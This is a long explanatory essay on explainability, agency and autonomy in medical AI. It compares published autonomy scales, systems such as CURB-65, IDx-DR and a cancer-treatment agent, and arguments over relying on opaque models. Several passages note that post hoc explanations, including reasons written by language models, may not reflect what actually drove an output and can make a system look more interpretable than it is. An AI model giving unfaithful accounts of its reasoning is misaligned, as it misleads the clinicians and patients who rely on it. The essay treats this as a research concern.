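# Explainability and agency in medical AI: how they should shape its use in different clinical settings

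## What explainability and agency mean in clinical AI

Clinical artificial intelligence (AI) is software that uses data about a patient, such as a scan, a heart tracing or consultation notes, to produce information relevant to their care, such as a measurement, a risk estimate, a diagnosis or a dose. Much of it uses machine learning, in which a program derives rules from many past cases instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Hospitals use such software to mark suspicious areas on mammograms and to alert doctors to a probable stroke on a brain scan. Developers are also beginning to test systems that work through a whole case, looking up guidelines and running calculations before proposing a treatment.

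The explainability of a clinical AI system is the degree to which a person can learn why it gave a particular output, or how it works in general. Agency is how much of a clinical task the system plans, decides and carries out itself. It differs from autonomy, with which it is often confused, because autonomy is how far a system's output takes effect without a clinician's review. For example, a retinal screening system that diagnoses diabetic eye disease from a photograph has narrow agency because it does one small task, but it has full autonomy if no doctor checks its reading. A program that goes through a patient's entire record and drafts a complete diagnostic work-up for a doctor to approve has wide agency and very little autonomy.

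### Explainability

Researchers have not agreed on what explainability is. Hildt (2025), in *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, quotes three definitions that differ noticeably. Amann and colleagues want a person to be able to reconstruct why a system arrived at its prediction. Matulionyte and colleagues want an account of how the system generates its outputs. Chen and colleagues want the system to present and justify its reasons. This last requirement is looser than it looks, because a justification can be medically sound but unrelated to how the model reached its answer. Such a justification lacks faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation describes what actually determined the output.

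Kyrimi, McLachlan and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI*, tried to settle the definition of an explanation with a Delphi study, in which experts answer a questionnaire, the organisers revise it and the experts answer again. They invited 135 clinicians, developers and theorists of explanation, of whom 39 took part and only 18 answered both rounds. Many struggled to rate the definitions in the first round, mainly because they thought that the right definition depends on who needs the explanation and for what. A more abstract wording did better (69% gave it a 5 or a 6 out of 7), though participants still complained that it was vague. The researchers then used the comments to write a final version, which defines an explanation roughly as a tool that helps a user to see how a model works, what it is for and why it gave this output. They did not test that wording in a further round. They define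 "tool" as an extra component of the AI, so a model simple enough to read off a card would, strictly, come with no explanation.

An explanation can be global, covering the whole model, or local, covering a single output. CURB-65, a score doctors use to judge how dangerous a case of pneumonia is, gives a patient one point each for new confusion, raised blood urea, a breathing rate of 30 or more a minute, low blood pressure, and an age of 65 or over. That list is the complete global explanation. The local explanation for a 71-year-old woman who scores 3 might be that she is over 65, confused and breathing 34 times a minute. If a neural network, a model made of millions of adjustable numbers, estimated the same woman's risk of death from her chest X-ray, reading all those numbers would not explain how the network works or why it gave her that estimate.

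CURB-65 is an interpretable model, meaning one simple enough that a person can read directly how it works. Hildt lists linear and logistic regression, decision trees and rule-based systems among the methods that are explainable by design. Models built with these methods can still be too large to read directly, as a decision tree would be if it had four thousand branches instead of the four that fit on a pocket card.

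Developers can add a post hoc explanation to an opaque model, using a second method to produce an approximate account of the output, often a heat map over a scan or a list of weighted features. Hildt gives an example of the problems this approximation causes. Shad and colleagues had three neural networks sort brain scans into four grades, from no dementia to moderate dementia, each with an accuracy above 82%. They then used an explanation method called LIME to mark the brain regions that contributed to each network's classification, and the regions only partly overlapped between networks. The networks may have relied on different evidence, or LIME may have misidentified the regions they used, and a doctor looking at the three maps could not tell which.

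Opacity, the lack of explainability, can also have causes that a heat map cannot address. Hildt cites the technology scholar Jenna Burrell, who distinguishes three sources of opacity: a company or state keeps the workings secret, the person looking lacks the technical skill to follow them, or the model is too complex. Each calls for a different remedy. If a vendor keeps a simple formula secret under a licence, even an interpretable score is opaque to the doctors who use it until the vendor discloses the formula. A nurse who cannot read a regression table needs training or a better display. Research on explainable AI mostly addresses complexity. Ursin, Lindner and colleagues (2023), who use "explicability" for any reduction of opacity, add in *Levels of explicability for medical artificial intelligence* that greater accuracy often comes with more opacity. This is disputed, but if true, it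 explains why anyone would buy an opaque model.

### Agency and autonomy

Philosophers usually define agency as the capacity to act intentionally, which is hard to apply to software because acting intentionally seems to require a mind. Ranisch and Salloch (2026) discuss some ways around this problem in their preprint, *Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship*. One is Leonard Dung's proposal to replace the yes-or-no question of whether a system is an agent with a profile of how much goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy, planning and intentionality it has. On that account autonomy is a component of agency, which may be why the medical literature often uses the two words interchangeably.

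The working definition of agency in medicine is less demanding. Ahn (2026), in *Are artificial intelligence (AI) agents ready for medicine and biomedical research?*, counts a system as an agent if it pursues a goal by repeatedly observing, choosing an action, using a tool, taking in the result and revising its next step. Fluent writing alone is not enough. Ahn arranges systems built on language models (programs trained on huge amounts of text to produce text) along a spectrum. A chatbot that answers a prompt has the least agency. A model that looks up documents before it answers has a little more, and one that calls a calculator or a database has more than that. Workflow agents, which plan and execute a series of steps, rank higher still. Groups of agents that divide up roles, and systems that use experimental results to choose their next action, have the most.

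Ahn also points out that in many of these systems the language model acts only by writing instructions, which the surrounding software carries out before returning the results to the model. A hospital can therefore reduce a system's agency by restricting what that software will do, without changing the model.

None of this determines whether a clinician sees the result before it reaches the patient. Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, treat that as a separate matter of human control and oversight, but then inconsistently describe drafting a set of orders for approval and placing an order autonomously as different levels of agency. The planning may be identical in both cases. They differ mostly in autonomy, meaning whether a doctor looks at the orders before they take effect.

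It is important to distinguish autonomy from agency because they go wrong in different ways. When a system has high autonomy, its errors can reach the patient without anyone checking them. Wide agency means a long chain of steps, and Baydili and colleagues warn that an early mistake, such as retrieving the wrong patient's record, carries through to every later step. The result could be a plausible plan for the wrong patient, and a doctor who reviews only the final plan may well approve it. Wide agency can therefore weaken human review even where autonomy is low.

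A clinical AI system has a human in the loop if a clinician reviews each output before it takes effect, and a human on the loop if the system acts while a person watches its performance and can intervene. For example, an anaesthetic pump that adjusts its own flow according to the patient's brain waves, with an anaesthetist at the bedside, has a human on the loop. Ranisch and Salloch call oversight in the loop participatory and oversight on the loop supervisory, and think the choice between them should depend on both the risks and the reliability of the technology.

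Keeping a human in the loop can be a formality. Baydili and colleagues consider it insufficient when clinicians cannot reliably detect errors, lack time to question the outputs or have too many outputs to review. They would put the human check before an irreversible action instead of adding it as a final review.

### The published scales

Four levels of autonomy cover most of what clinical systems do: the system informs, recommends an action, acts under clinician supervision, or acts alone. Researchers and professional bodies have published more than half a dozen autonomy scales, several modelled on the one for self-driving cars, and their levels do not match.

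Festor, Habli and colleagues (2021), in *Levels of Autonomy and Safety Assurance for AI-based Clinical Decision Systems*, ask who makes the final decision at each level of autonomy. Level 0 is care without AI. At level 1, clinicians can see the AI's recommendation and may ignore it. At level 2, the AI changes a drug dose itself while a doctor continually checks. At level 3, the continuous checking stops but a human remains available, and the system has to recognise situations it cannot handle and ask for help. Their example is a ventilator that adapts to the patient to speed up weaning from breathing support. Level 4 has no human backup, and they thought it unrealistic for drug dosing and possibly undesirable anywhere in healthcare. They place the burden of responsibility on the human up to level 2 and on the AI from level 3.

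Bitterman and colleagues proposed five levels of autonomy for medical AI, which *When Doctors and AI Interact* lists as data presentation, clinical decision support, conditional automation, high automation and full automation. The same paper questions this classification, arguing that "autonomy" is hard to define for algorithms that depend on so many human contributors.

The American Medical Association (AMA) had a more practical reason to classify. It publishes the codes with which American doctors bill insurers, and it needed words for work that a machine does. Frank, Jarrin and colleagues (2022), in *Developing current procedural terminology codes that describe the work performed by machines*, explain the three classes that took effect in January 2022:

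- Assistive software detects something, such as a suspicious area on a breast image, and the physician does the rest.
- Augmentative software analyses or measures, for instance by estimating from a CT scan how far a narrowed coronary artery restricts blood flow, and the physician interprets the figure.
- Autonomous software interprets the data and reaches a clinical conclusion with no physician involved at the time. The example is the retinal exam.

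The autonomous class has three sub-levels. At sub-level I, the software offers options that a physician must put into effect. At sub-level II, it initiates them but gives an alert and a chance to override. At sub-level III, it initiates them and leaves it to the physician to intervene. The paper lists Digital Diagnostics, the company behind the retinal screener, among its author affiliations, so not everyone who defined these levels was disinterested.

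David Lyell's group at Macquarie University sorted devices approved by the US Food and Drug Administration by how the clinician and the device divide the work. Macquarie University's *AI will enhance healthcare, but caution is needed* gives an example of each class. With an assistive device, the clinician and the device both look for cancers on a mammogram, and the clinician decides whether to agree with the device's marks. With autonomous information, the device quantifies the heart rhythm and clinicians use the figure. With an autonomous decision, the device makes the clinical decision itself. For example, the retinal screener IDx-DR detects diabetic retinopathy, and a general practitioner refers the patient without interpreting the photographs.

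The newest of the five is for agents. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes assisted systems, which respond to explicit requests and need confirmation for every decision, from cooperative systems, which break a task into parts and choose tools but still submit the result for review. Its fully autonomous systems would run a whole workflow and call a human only for exceptions.

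The table below fits the five scales to the four levels. The fit is rough, since nobody designed these scales to match.

| Scale | Informs | Recommends an action | Acts under clinician supervision | Acts alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitterman | data presentation | clinical decision support | conditional automation | high and full automation |
| Lyell, as Macquarie University describes it | assistive; autonomous information | assistive | autonomous decision | autonomous decision |
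| Festor and colleagues | level 1 | level 1 | level 2 | levels 3 and 4 |
| AMA, as Frank and colleagues describe it | assistive; augmentative | autonomous, sub-level I | autonomous, sub-level II | autonomous, sub-level III |
| Zhu and colleagues | assisted | assisted; cooperative | no level | fully autonomous |

The scales can rate the same software very differently. Festor and colleagues put software that detects a likely stroke on a brain scan and alerts a physician at level 1, because it only supports clinicians. Under Lyell's definition, it seems to belong in the top class, because it determines which patient needs attention first. Neither rating is wrong, because the software sets the order of the queue without human approval but doesn't decide treatment. Its autonomy therefore depends on whether the task is prioritising patients or deciding how to treat them.

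The retinal screener raises the same difficulty. *Real-World and Regulatory Perspectives of Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Imaging* assigns it to full automation, the highest level. Yet that label comes from a scheme for driving, where it means a car that can go anywhere, while the screener tests for only one eye disease. On the AMA's scale it is clearly autonomous, but it could sit as low as sub-level I because a doctor still has to make the referral. The most defensible answer is that it makes the diagnosis alone and people do everything afterwards.

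Zhu and colleagues hold that no current system fully reaches their top level. This is consistent with the discussion above because their top level measures breadth as well as independence. It requires a system to do the whole job, from checking image quality through the diagnosis and the report to scheduling the follow-up. Their assisted and cooperative levels differ only in agency, since a clinician reviews the output at both. Gao and colleagues' scale for biomedical agents focuses even more on agency, under the name of autonomy. *Agentic systems in computational pathology* describes it as a scale on which systems rise by choosing their own subtasks and tools, and later by generating hypotheses.

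Lyell's middle class captures a risk that the four levels miss. When a device measures heart rhythm, often nobody repeats the measurement, so any error enters the doctor's decision unexamined. This risk is easy to overlook because the device only informs. The marks on a mammogram, by contrast, are at least checked.

Festor and colleagues also argue that a system becomes autonomous when it no longer works to a precise human specification, a sense of the word that is unrelated to whether a doctor reviews its output. Their own system, the AI Clinician, recommends doses of fluids and blood-pressure drugs for sepsis, a severe infection with organ failure. It learned by reinforcement learning, searching for the strategy with the best expected outcome rather than just copying what doctors did. Their argument has some force because there is no agreed best treatment for sepsis to check a recommendation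 against, so a doctor who reviews every dose may still not know which ones to reject.

A single label hides a lot, so *Toward Autonomous Clinics* proposes reporting four things separately: what the robot can sense and execute, what the AI can recommend, how far the workflow proceeds without input, and who approves, overrides and answers for it. This is clumsier than a number from 0 to 5, but probably better. The one boundary most scales share is the point where a system stops informing and starts acting. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* puts it at level 3, where a dentist authorises the plan for an implant and a robot carries out bounded parts of it, with checkpoints before any irreversible step.

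### Four systems, and the severity of harm

CURB-65 is as explainable as a clinician could want and has almost no autonomy or agency. It only informs the doctor, who decides whether to admit the patient.

Hildt describes the second system, an alert tested at the emergency dispatch centre in Copenhagen. The software transcribes emergency calls as they happen, classifies each one and, if it detects a possible cardiac arrest, warns the dispatcher without giving a reason. The dispatcher may follow or ignore the warning, so the alert has the same level of autonomy as CURB-65, but it is at the opposite extreme of explainability.

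IDx-DR performs its one task autonomously. A general practitioner receives its finding and has no separate reading of the photograph to compare it with. Even a faithful heat map would be of limited use to someone who does not normally interpret retinal images.

The language-model agent is the hardest to classify. Ferber and colleagues, whose study Ahn reviews, built an agent that retrieves documents and calls calculators and specialist tools to help with cancer treatment decisions. They tested it on 20 fictional patients with gastrointestinal cancers. It used the right tool in 56 of the 64 cases that required one. Of the 245 parts of its answers, 223 were clinically correct and 6 were potentially harmful. Ahn calls the agent autonomous, and it did have wide agency, but it only made recommendations, and no real patients were involved.

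Its explainability is mixed. An agent of this kind can leave a record of tool calls and references that a doctor can check, which is more than the Copenhagen alert provides. But only 194 of the 257 references matched the claims they were meant to support. The reasons a language model writes out are also post hoc explanations. Baydili and colleagues group them with heat maps and suspect that most of these methods make a system seem more interpretable than it is.

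A hospital cannot judge how much to worry about a system from its explainability and autonomy alone. Festor and colleagues compare an AI that mows a lawn badly with one that fails to keep a car in its lane on the motorway. The two could have equal autonomy, but the second is obviously more dangerous. The same applies to the four systems. IDx-DR has the most autonomy, but diabetic eye disease usually develops slowly, so a later screening may catch what this one missed. The Copenhagen alert only informs the dispatcher, but a cardiac arrest that both miss can kill within minutes, and a false alarm may tie up an ambulance that another patient needs.

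European device law classifies medical software partly by how much harm a wrong decision could cause. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* explains that software that informs a diagnosis or treatment falls into Class IIa by default. It moves to Class IIb if a wrong decision could cause serious deterioration in health, and to Class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. The same paper notes that the distinction between informing and driving a decision depends on the manufacturer's intent, even though a system's actual influence depends on how people behave. For example, a dispatcher with a caller on the line has only seconds to weigh an alert, and may simply follow it even if the manufacturer describes it as advice.

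## Arguments over whether clinicians may rely on AI they cannot explain

Philosophers, doctors and lawyers disagree about whether the Copenhagen dispatcher may act on a cardiac arrest warning that comes without a reason. Freyer (2024) and two colleagues found 44 papers from 2016 to 2024 that take a position on whether medical AI must be explainable to be ethically acceptable. In 17 of them the authors say it must, and in 27 they say there is no such general requirement. Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, reviewed 34 papers and found neither a consensus nor a trend. Alex London and Luciano Floridi came up repeatedly. London puts accuracy above explainability, while Floridi wants to add "explicability" to the four usual principles of medical ethics (autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good and justice).

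Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, describes two positions. On the Explanation View, a clinician may use an opaque model's output only if she gets a post hoc explanation that lets her understand why the model produced it. On the Validation View, she may use the output if the system has passed the kind of safety and reliability tests that medicine applies to drugs and devices. The two views conflict over any system that has passed its tests but comes with no explanation.

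### Arguments for requiring an explanation

One argument is that clinicians have a duty to justify their decisions, and a clinician who doesn't know why a system produced an output cannot justify acting on it, so she may not do so. Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu (2025), in *Critical Engagement*, describe a doctor who has settled on treatment X when an opaque model with a better record than human doctors recommends treatment Y. She can either stay with X, knowing that its expected result is worse, or switch to Y, abandoning her own judgement without learning what was wrong with it.

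The best reply is that a good track record itself justifies relying on an AI system. Blackman and Veerapen add that a doctor weighs the system's output with everything else she knows, as she does with clinical guidelines, and about half of guideline recommendations rest on expert opinion alone. This comparison is a little generous to AI, because guideline panels usually publish their reasons, even if the only reason is that the experts agreed. Kempt and Nagel, philosophers whom both Freyer and Lim discuss, suggest that a second doctor could settle a disagreement between the first doctor and the machine.

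These replies defeat the argument as a general rule, but the doctor's difficulty remains when she has reason to think her patient is unusual, because she cannot tell from a model's overall record whether its recommendation accounts for that. Lim and colleagues imagine a transparent model that recommends Y partly because of the patient's ethnicity. The doctor investigates, finds a genetic risk she had overlooked and changes her mind. With an opaque model, she could only have deferred to the recommendation or rejected it. They conclude that transparency is a reason to prefer a model, but that an opaque model's greater accuracy could outweigh it.

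A different argument is that systems must be explainable because patients must be able to make informed choices about treatment and contest decisions about themselves. They cannot do either if nobody can tell them why a system made its recommendation. Amann and colleagues hold a version of this view. Holm borrows an example from Bjerring and Busch in which an opaque system ranks the treatments for a woman with breast cancer and recommends removing both breasts. Her surgeon can tell her the side effects and how accurate the system is, but not why this operation should do better than the alternatives. Holm thinks accuracy alone may be enough for some medical decisions, though not for those that doctor and patient are supposed to make together.

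Opponents reply that consent has never required an account of mechanisms. Blackman and Veerapen point to idiopathic diagnoses, where the cause is unknown, and cite an estimate that up to two thirds of patients get no biomedical explanation for at least one of their symptoms. They also argue that a clinician who has other evidence about the treatment can use it to explain the choice, and that a clinician without such evidence couldn't assess the system's explanation anyway. This overlooks a third case, as in Lim's example, where the explanation leads the clinician to evidence she can check.

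Still, the opponents are right that the reasons for a model's output can differ from a patient's reasons for choosing a treatment. Muralidharan and colleagues, whom Lim and colleagues discuss, imagine a patient called Hal, for whom a system recommends palliative care over chemotherapy. A faithful explanation shows that the system gave a lot of weight to his playing badminton. Hal now knows why the system made its recommendation, but he is no better placed to decide. He and the woman with breast cancer both need medical evidence about how patients like them do under each option. The consent argument therefore shows that patients need reasons for a treatment, but those reasons don't have to come from inside the model. If an opaque recommendation is the only ground for an irreversible operation, nobody has those reasons, and the surgeon shouldn't operate.

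Patients need even less explanation of the model to contest a decision. According to Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm (a different Holm), they need to know how the system used their data, how it might be biased, how well it performs and what part it played in the decision. A hospital could provide all of this for a completely opaque model.

The strongest argument for explanation is that someone must be able to detect a model's errors and bias, and sometimes nobody can without seeing what the model relies on. Arbelaez Ossa, Starke and colleagues (2022), in *Re-focusing explainability in medicine*, retell a well-known case from Caruana and colleagues. A model for predicting death from pneumonia gave lower risks to patients with asthma. In the hospitals that supplied the data, such patients often went straight to intensive care, where aggressive treatment made them less likely to die. A doctor who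 used the model to decide whom to admit would have sent some of the most vulnerable patients home.

Comparing the system's outputs with patients' outcomes, group by group, would probably have missed this fault, although that is the test usually proposed for finding such faults. Asthma patients in the records did die less often, so the test would have counted the prediction as accurate. To find the fault, someone had to read the rule and question why asthma would protect anyone, or run a trial in which doctors followed the model's advice. Arbelaez Ossa and colleagues add that reading the mathematics would not have been enough without knowing how the hospitals treated these patients.

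This argument justifies giving developers and auditors a global explanation, but it doesn't show that clinicians need a local explanation with every output. According to Freyer and colleagues, several opponents of a general requirement accept that explanation methods help during development, but want regular audits once a system is in use. Another opponent, Da Silva, warns that a post hoc explanation can make a biased decision look justified.

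The last argument, from the philosopher Jocelyn Maclure, is political. It starts from public reason, the principle that when a decision affects people's vital interests, institutions owe them reasons they could accept as legitimate. Maclure argues that an institution relying on an opaque system cannot give such reasons, so it should use only systems it can explain. One objection is that human minds are opaque too. Maclure replies that individual judges and doctors may be, but courts and health services make up for it with hearings, reviews and appeals.

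The obvious reply to this point about institutions is that ethics boards, regulators and hospital committees already decide whether to allow drugs that nobody fully understands, and they can give public reasons for those decisions. They could do the same for an opaque AI system by citing trials, error rates and audits. Da Silva therefore asks for evidence of clinical performance instead of explanations. This seems right for deciding whether to allow a system onto the market, but it is less convincing for a decision about one person. A woman whom an algorithm has placed low on the waiting list for a liver wants to know why others are ahead of her, and she can't learn that from the regulator's approval of the algorithm.

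### Arguments against requiring one

London's double-standard argument is the most famous argument for letting clinicians rely on AI they cannot explain. Doctors accept treatments whose mechanism is unknown if there is good evidence that they work. There can be equally good evidence for an opaque AI system, so rejecting it for being opaque holds it to a higher standard than those treatments. Lithium is a common example of such a treatment. Arbelaez Ossa and colleagues add the most common antidepressants and general anaesthesia, which doctors used for many years without knowing exactly how it produced unconsciousness.

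Defenders of explanation reply that the evidence for AI is more likely to be confounded, meaning that something other than the system's merit produced the good result, as with the pneumonia model. A randomised drug trial assigns treatment by chance, so doctors' habits cannot distort the comparison, whereas the results of a model tested on old records reflect those habits. But this is an objection to weak evidence, and a randomised trial of the AI system would largely resolve it. London's argument therefore holds against anyone who demands to know the mechanism on principle, but it doesn't justify relying on a system tested only on old records.

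Doctors also know a good deal about treatments they don't fully understand. An anaesthetist knows the risks of the drug and which patients need special care. Arbelaez Ossa and colleagues give a similar example from AI, a model that distinguished melanoma from harmless moles very well, provided the photographs were good. A doctor who knows this can ignore the result from a blurred picture, and understanding the algorithm wouldn't change her decision.

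Durán and Jongsma argue that if a process is reliable enough, a person is justified in believing what it produces. Since some opaque systems have proved reliable, they conclude that clinicians are justified in believing those systems' outputs. Holm's main objection is that believing an output doesn't settle what to do. He imagines a patient called Hannah, for whom a certain treatment would be very bad because it would end an activity she cares about, and no accuracy figure includes that harm.

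Both sides can be right, because a diagnosis and a treatment recommendation are different kinds of output. A system's reliability can justify a doctor's belief that a mole is malignant. A recommendation to operate also involves a judgement about what matters, such as whether an extra year of life is worth a disability. The doctor at least needs to know what the system was built to maximise, or she cannot tell whether her patient would want the same thing. The system also has to be reliable for that particular patient. Blackman and Veerapen say a clinician can compare her patient with the people in the training data, but this is possible only if the developer discloses who they were.

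Opponents of requiring explainability often say that it would reduce accuracy, and Blackman and Veerapen offer a short proof. The explainable algorithms for a task are a subset of all the algorithms that could do it, so the best explainable one can at most equal the best overall. This is correct but proves very little, because the loss of accuracy may be zero and hospitals don't choose from all possible algorithms. They choose from the handful that developers have managed to build with limited data, and the best of those could easily be a simple, explainable one. Some authors in Freyer's review say that people assert the trade-off much more often than they demonstrate it.

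Other critics think explanations can do harm. Post hoc explanations may not reflect how a model actually reached its output, but clinicians will tend to assume they do, so requiring them could make decisions worse. Ghassemi and colleagues point out that a heat map over a lung scan marks an area without showing what about it affected the output. The doctor then assumes it was whatever she would have looked for herself. Babic and colleagues say such explanations give only an illusion of understanding.

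Holm replies that good explanations are often simplified. The ideal gas law falsely treats molecules as points that don't attract each other, yet it helps people understand how gases behave. But physicists know roughly when the gas law stops working, whereas a doctor looking at a heat map usually doesn't know when it is unreliable. Holm acknowledges that explanation methods still have to reach the standard of well-tested scientific models.

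A system that writes its reasons in fluent prose could be even more misleading. Lim and colleagues compare it to a doctor who hires a brilliant rhetorician to defend all her decisions, including the bad ones. The rhetorician's arguments should not reassure her patients.

The false-confidence argument is therefore a good reason not to require a post hoc explanation for every opaque model, at least until someone shows that the explanations are faithful. It does not apply to interpretable models. Hatherley et al., Afnan et al. and Quinn et al. accept the criticism of post hoc methods and conclude that medicine should use only interpretable models.

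### How the reasons divide

Freyer and colleagues sort the reasons into nine kinds for a general requirement and eleven against, most of which come in pairs. The table shows how many papers they cite for each side of a pair, and one paper can appear in several rows.

| Subject of dispute | Supports a requirement | Does not support one |
|---|---|---|
| Consent, shared decisions and patient autonomy | 8 | 7 |
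| Trust and uptake | 7 | 6 |
| Responsibility | 6 | 3 |
| Finding bias | 4 | 3 |
| Comparison with the rest of medicine | 3 | 4 |
| Trade-off with accuracy | 2 | 3 |
| Whether explanations prevent or cause misplaced confidence | 1 | 6 |

Four papers also argue that explanations help doctors respect a patient's values, and one argues that they increase the clinician's own autonomy. On the other side, most of the reasons that have no direct counterpart make the need for explanations depend on the case. Six papers argue that it depends on the system's risks, four that large benefits or a lack of alternatives can outweigh opacity, and two that it depends on the values and abilities of the people involved. Three more argue that doctors can meet their duty to explain risks and benefits by being open about the system.

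These numbers describe the debate but don't establish which side is right. One person screened the papers, which Freyer and colleagues acknowledge could have missed up to 13% of the relevant ones. The two sides may also disagree less than the 17-to-27 split suggests, because many opponents of requiring explainability still want developers to disclose a system's design, training data and test results. Freyer and colleagues count this disclosure separately, as transparency, but accept that it could also count as a level of explainability.

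### Whether autonomy changes the answer

Ten of the 27 papers against a general requirement say that the need for explanation may vary with factors such as the risk, the usual standard of care and how much the system automates. Blackman and Veerapen distinguish systems by how much they automate. They conclude that fair procedure and European fundamental rights rule out opaque systems that decide autonomously, but that nothing in the literature rules out an opaque system with a human in the loop. They complain that many advocates of explanation write as if every opaque system made its decisions alone. If a committee uses an opaque score as one consideration in allocating treatment, its members can still give a patient their reasons and hear her appeal.

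That is only true if the members have reasons of their own. If they have two minutes for each patient and always follow the score, the patient is no better off than if the software had decided alone, even though the members formally approved the decision. Blackman and Veerapen cite a study in which radiologists struggled to tell accurate AI predictions from inaccurate ones, which supports this worry. Having a human in the loop answers the fairness objection if that person could have decided differently and can explain why they didn't.

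Their conclusion about autonomous systems also needs qualifying. When no clinician reads the output, nobody has to justify following it or resolve a disagreement with it, and nobody can notice that it looks odd. An explanation attached to each case is therefore useful only later, if at all, to an auditor, a patient who contests the result or someone investigating an injury.

The retinal screener IDx-DR shows how much the need for an explanation depends on the task. If it wrongly detects diabetic eye disease, a specialist can examine the patient's eyes and correct the mistake, and neither of them needs to know how the software reached its result. If it misses the disease, the patient has no reason to contest the result, so a right to an explanation won't help her. Only a later screening, or an audit in which specialists check a sample of the photographs classed as healthy, is likely to catch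 the error. If she loses sight and seeks redress, she will need the stored photograph and the software version that read it. An explanation might help her show what went wrong, but a specialist's reading of the same photograph might work just as well.

The case against an autonomous black box is therefore fairly weak when somebody can check its answers independently, but much stronger when nobody can. If an opaque system alone decided the order of a transplant list, no examination could show that the order was wrong. A patient could challenge only the criteria, which she couldn't do without knowing them.

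When an AI system has wide freedom to act on its own, a doctor reviewing its final plan needs a log of the earlier steps as well as an explanation, because the explanation can be sensible even if the system used the wrong patient's record. The surrounding software can keep this log even if the model is opaque.

### What meaningful human control asks for

Some ethicists think the debate should focus less on explanations and more on whether people are really in control. They call this "meaningful human control", a term from the debate on autonomous weapons. Hille, Hummel and Braun recount in *Outgrowing the infancy?* (2023) that the European Parliament passed a resolution in 2018 in favour of banning weapons that lack such control. They also reviewed the medical literature for *Meaningful Human Control over AI for Health?* (2023) and found no robust version of the concept for health. They propose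 dividing it into enabling, exercising and evaluating control.

In *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight*, Omeljančiuk, Peičius and colleagues (2026) argue that the clinician's judgement should take priority over the AI's output, and that she should be free to choose which of the hospital's tools to use for a given patient. They also argue that patients should know when AI was used in their care. The clinician should be able to trace how a decision was reached and, as far as possible, have it explained. If an AI that reads images cannot be explained, they would accept her knowing how it performed in testing, how it tends to fail and which patients its training data covered.

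The most practical requirement from Omeljančiuk and colleagues is a ban on forced automation. For example, a radiologist's software might move straight to the next scan when she accepts a finding but require a written justification when she rejects one. She has the authority to overrule the software, but at the end of a long shift she probably won't. They want rejecting an output to be as easy as accepting it, and they want hospitals to protect clinicians from audit pressure and performance targets when they depart from it for good reason, neither of which is guaranteed by having a clinician sign the report.

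They also accept that a clinician who ignores a tool of proven accuracy without a reason is failing in her duty. In their view, she must consult it but need not defer to it. This is sensible, but they add that when technical performance conflicts with the clinician's ability to act as a moral agent, that ability must take priority. This is hard to accept if the better-performing system would save more patients, because the main reason to protect a doctor's judgement is that it protects patients.

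Their account also fits poorly with systems that act alone, since it places control in the consultation between clinician and patient. Hille and colleagues' division between enabling control and evaluating it seems more flexible. People could enable control over a retinal screening system by deciding which clinics may use it and which photographs it must reject, and they could evaluate that control by checking what the system missed.

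*Epistemic Justice as a Condition for Meaningful Human Control Over Medical AI* (2026) argues that human control over medical AI suffers when patients' or clinicians' objections don't get a proper hearing. For example, a nurse might notice that a sepsis alert keeps missing a certain kind of patient. If nobody acts on her reports, she has no control over the alert, however well she understands it.

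### What argument alone cannot settle

Several of these disputes depend on empirical questions. Lim and colleagues expect explanations to keep doctors skilled and reduce over-reliance on a system, while Ghassemi and colleagues expect them to mislead. Only experiments with clinicians can show which happens, and the answer may differ between kinds of explanation. Other questions are technical, such as whether a heat map is faithful and how much accuracy, if any, a hospital gives up by choosing an interpretable model for a particular task. Freyer and colleagues also suggest measuring how opaque doctors' own decisions are, which would give the double-standard argument a firmer empirical basis.

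Even with all of these facts, people would still have to decide how much an explanation is worth. Suppose an opaque model misses 10 cancers in every 1,000 and an interpretable one misses 12. Many patients would choose the opaque model. Blackman and Veerapen cite research in which members of the public trusted accurate systems more than understandable ones. But a patient who wants to question her diagnosis, or who suspects that the data included few people like her, could reasonably prefer the interpretable model.

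## How the need for explanation differs between clinical settings

A dispatcher in Copenhagen has a few seconds to act on a cardiac arrest warning, while a doctor who suspects early Alzheimer's disease can take weeks and order more tests. An explanation that helps the doctor could be useless to the dispatcher. Besides the time available, settings differ in whether anyone can check the output, how serious and permanent a mistake would be, how much the decision depends on the patient's values, and whether a clinician is present. The table compares six uses on these points, but its entries are rough and individual patients could be exceptions.

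| Use | Time to decide | Ways to check the output | Harm from a mistake | Role of values | Who reads the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiac arrest alert | seconds | questions to the caller | death within minutes | small | dispatcher |
| Alzheimer's disease on a brain scan | weeks | other tests, follow-up | needless distress or a late diagnosis | moderate | doctor |
| Adult ADHD assessment | weeks | a senior psychiatrist | wrong or delayed treatment | moderate | junior clinician or nurse |
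| Advice on a moral dilemma | hours to days | none that everyone accepts | possibly irreversible | decisive | doctor, ethics committee or family |
| Removing an infant's breathing tube | hours | bedside examination | an emergency, possibly death | large | intensive care team |
| Tuberculosis screening by X-ray | minutes to days | laboratory test, mostly after a positive result | untreated, infectious disease | small | sometimes no clinician |

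Hildt analyses the first four uses and finds that the need for explanation varies considerably between them. The analysis draws on published literature rather than observations of users, so its claims about what doctors and patients need are mostly informed guesses. A dispatcher would need any explanation to be instant and easy to judge. Hildt suspects that dispatchers largely ignored the alert in its trial partly because it gave no reasons, but nobody has investigated why they ignored it. In the other three uses, Hildt would tell patients about the AI and let them decline it, but an emergency call leaves no time for this.

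### Alzheimer's disease on brain scans

Doctors and patients need different explanations of an Alzheimer's result. The doctor wants to know whether the network's classification is plausible. The patient, who has just heard that he may have an incurable disease that will destroy his memory, wants to know how sure the doctor is and what comes next. Hildt thinks it would be inadequate to give anyone this diagnosis without explaining the medical details.

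The heat maps in this case do neither job well. Like the lung maps that Ghassemi and colleagues criticise, they don't show what about a region mattered. If one highlights the hippocampus, which typically shrinks early in Alzheimer's disease, the doctor will probably feel reassured even if the network responded to something else. Hildt would expect networks that do the same task to rely on much the same regions. Since the maps for the three networks differed, a doctor who saw only one map would trust it more than they should.

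Hildt also worries that adding LIME, the method that produced the maps, could make the system less accurate. LIME can't do this directly, because it runs after the network has classified the scan and doesn't change the classification. But a convincing map could lead to a worse diagnosis by persuading the doctor to accept a wrong classification.

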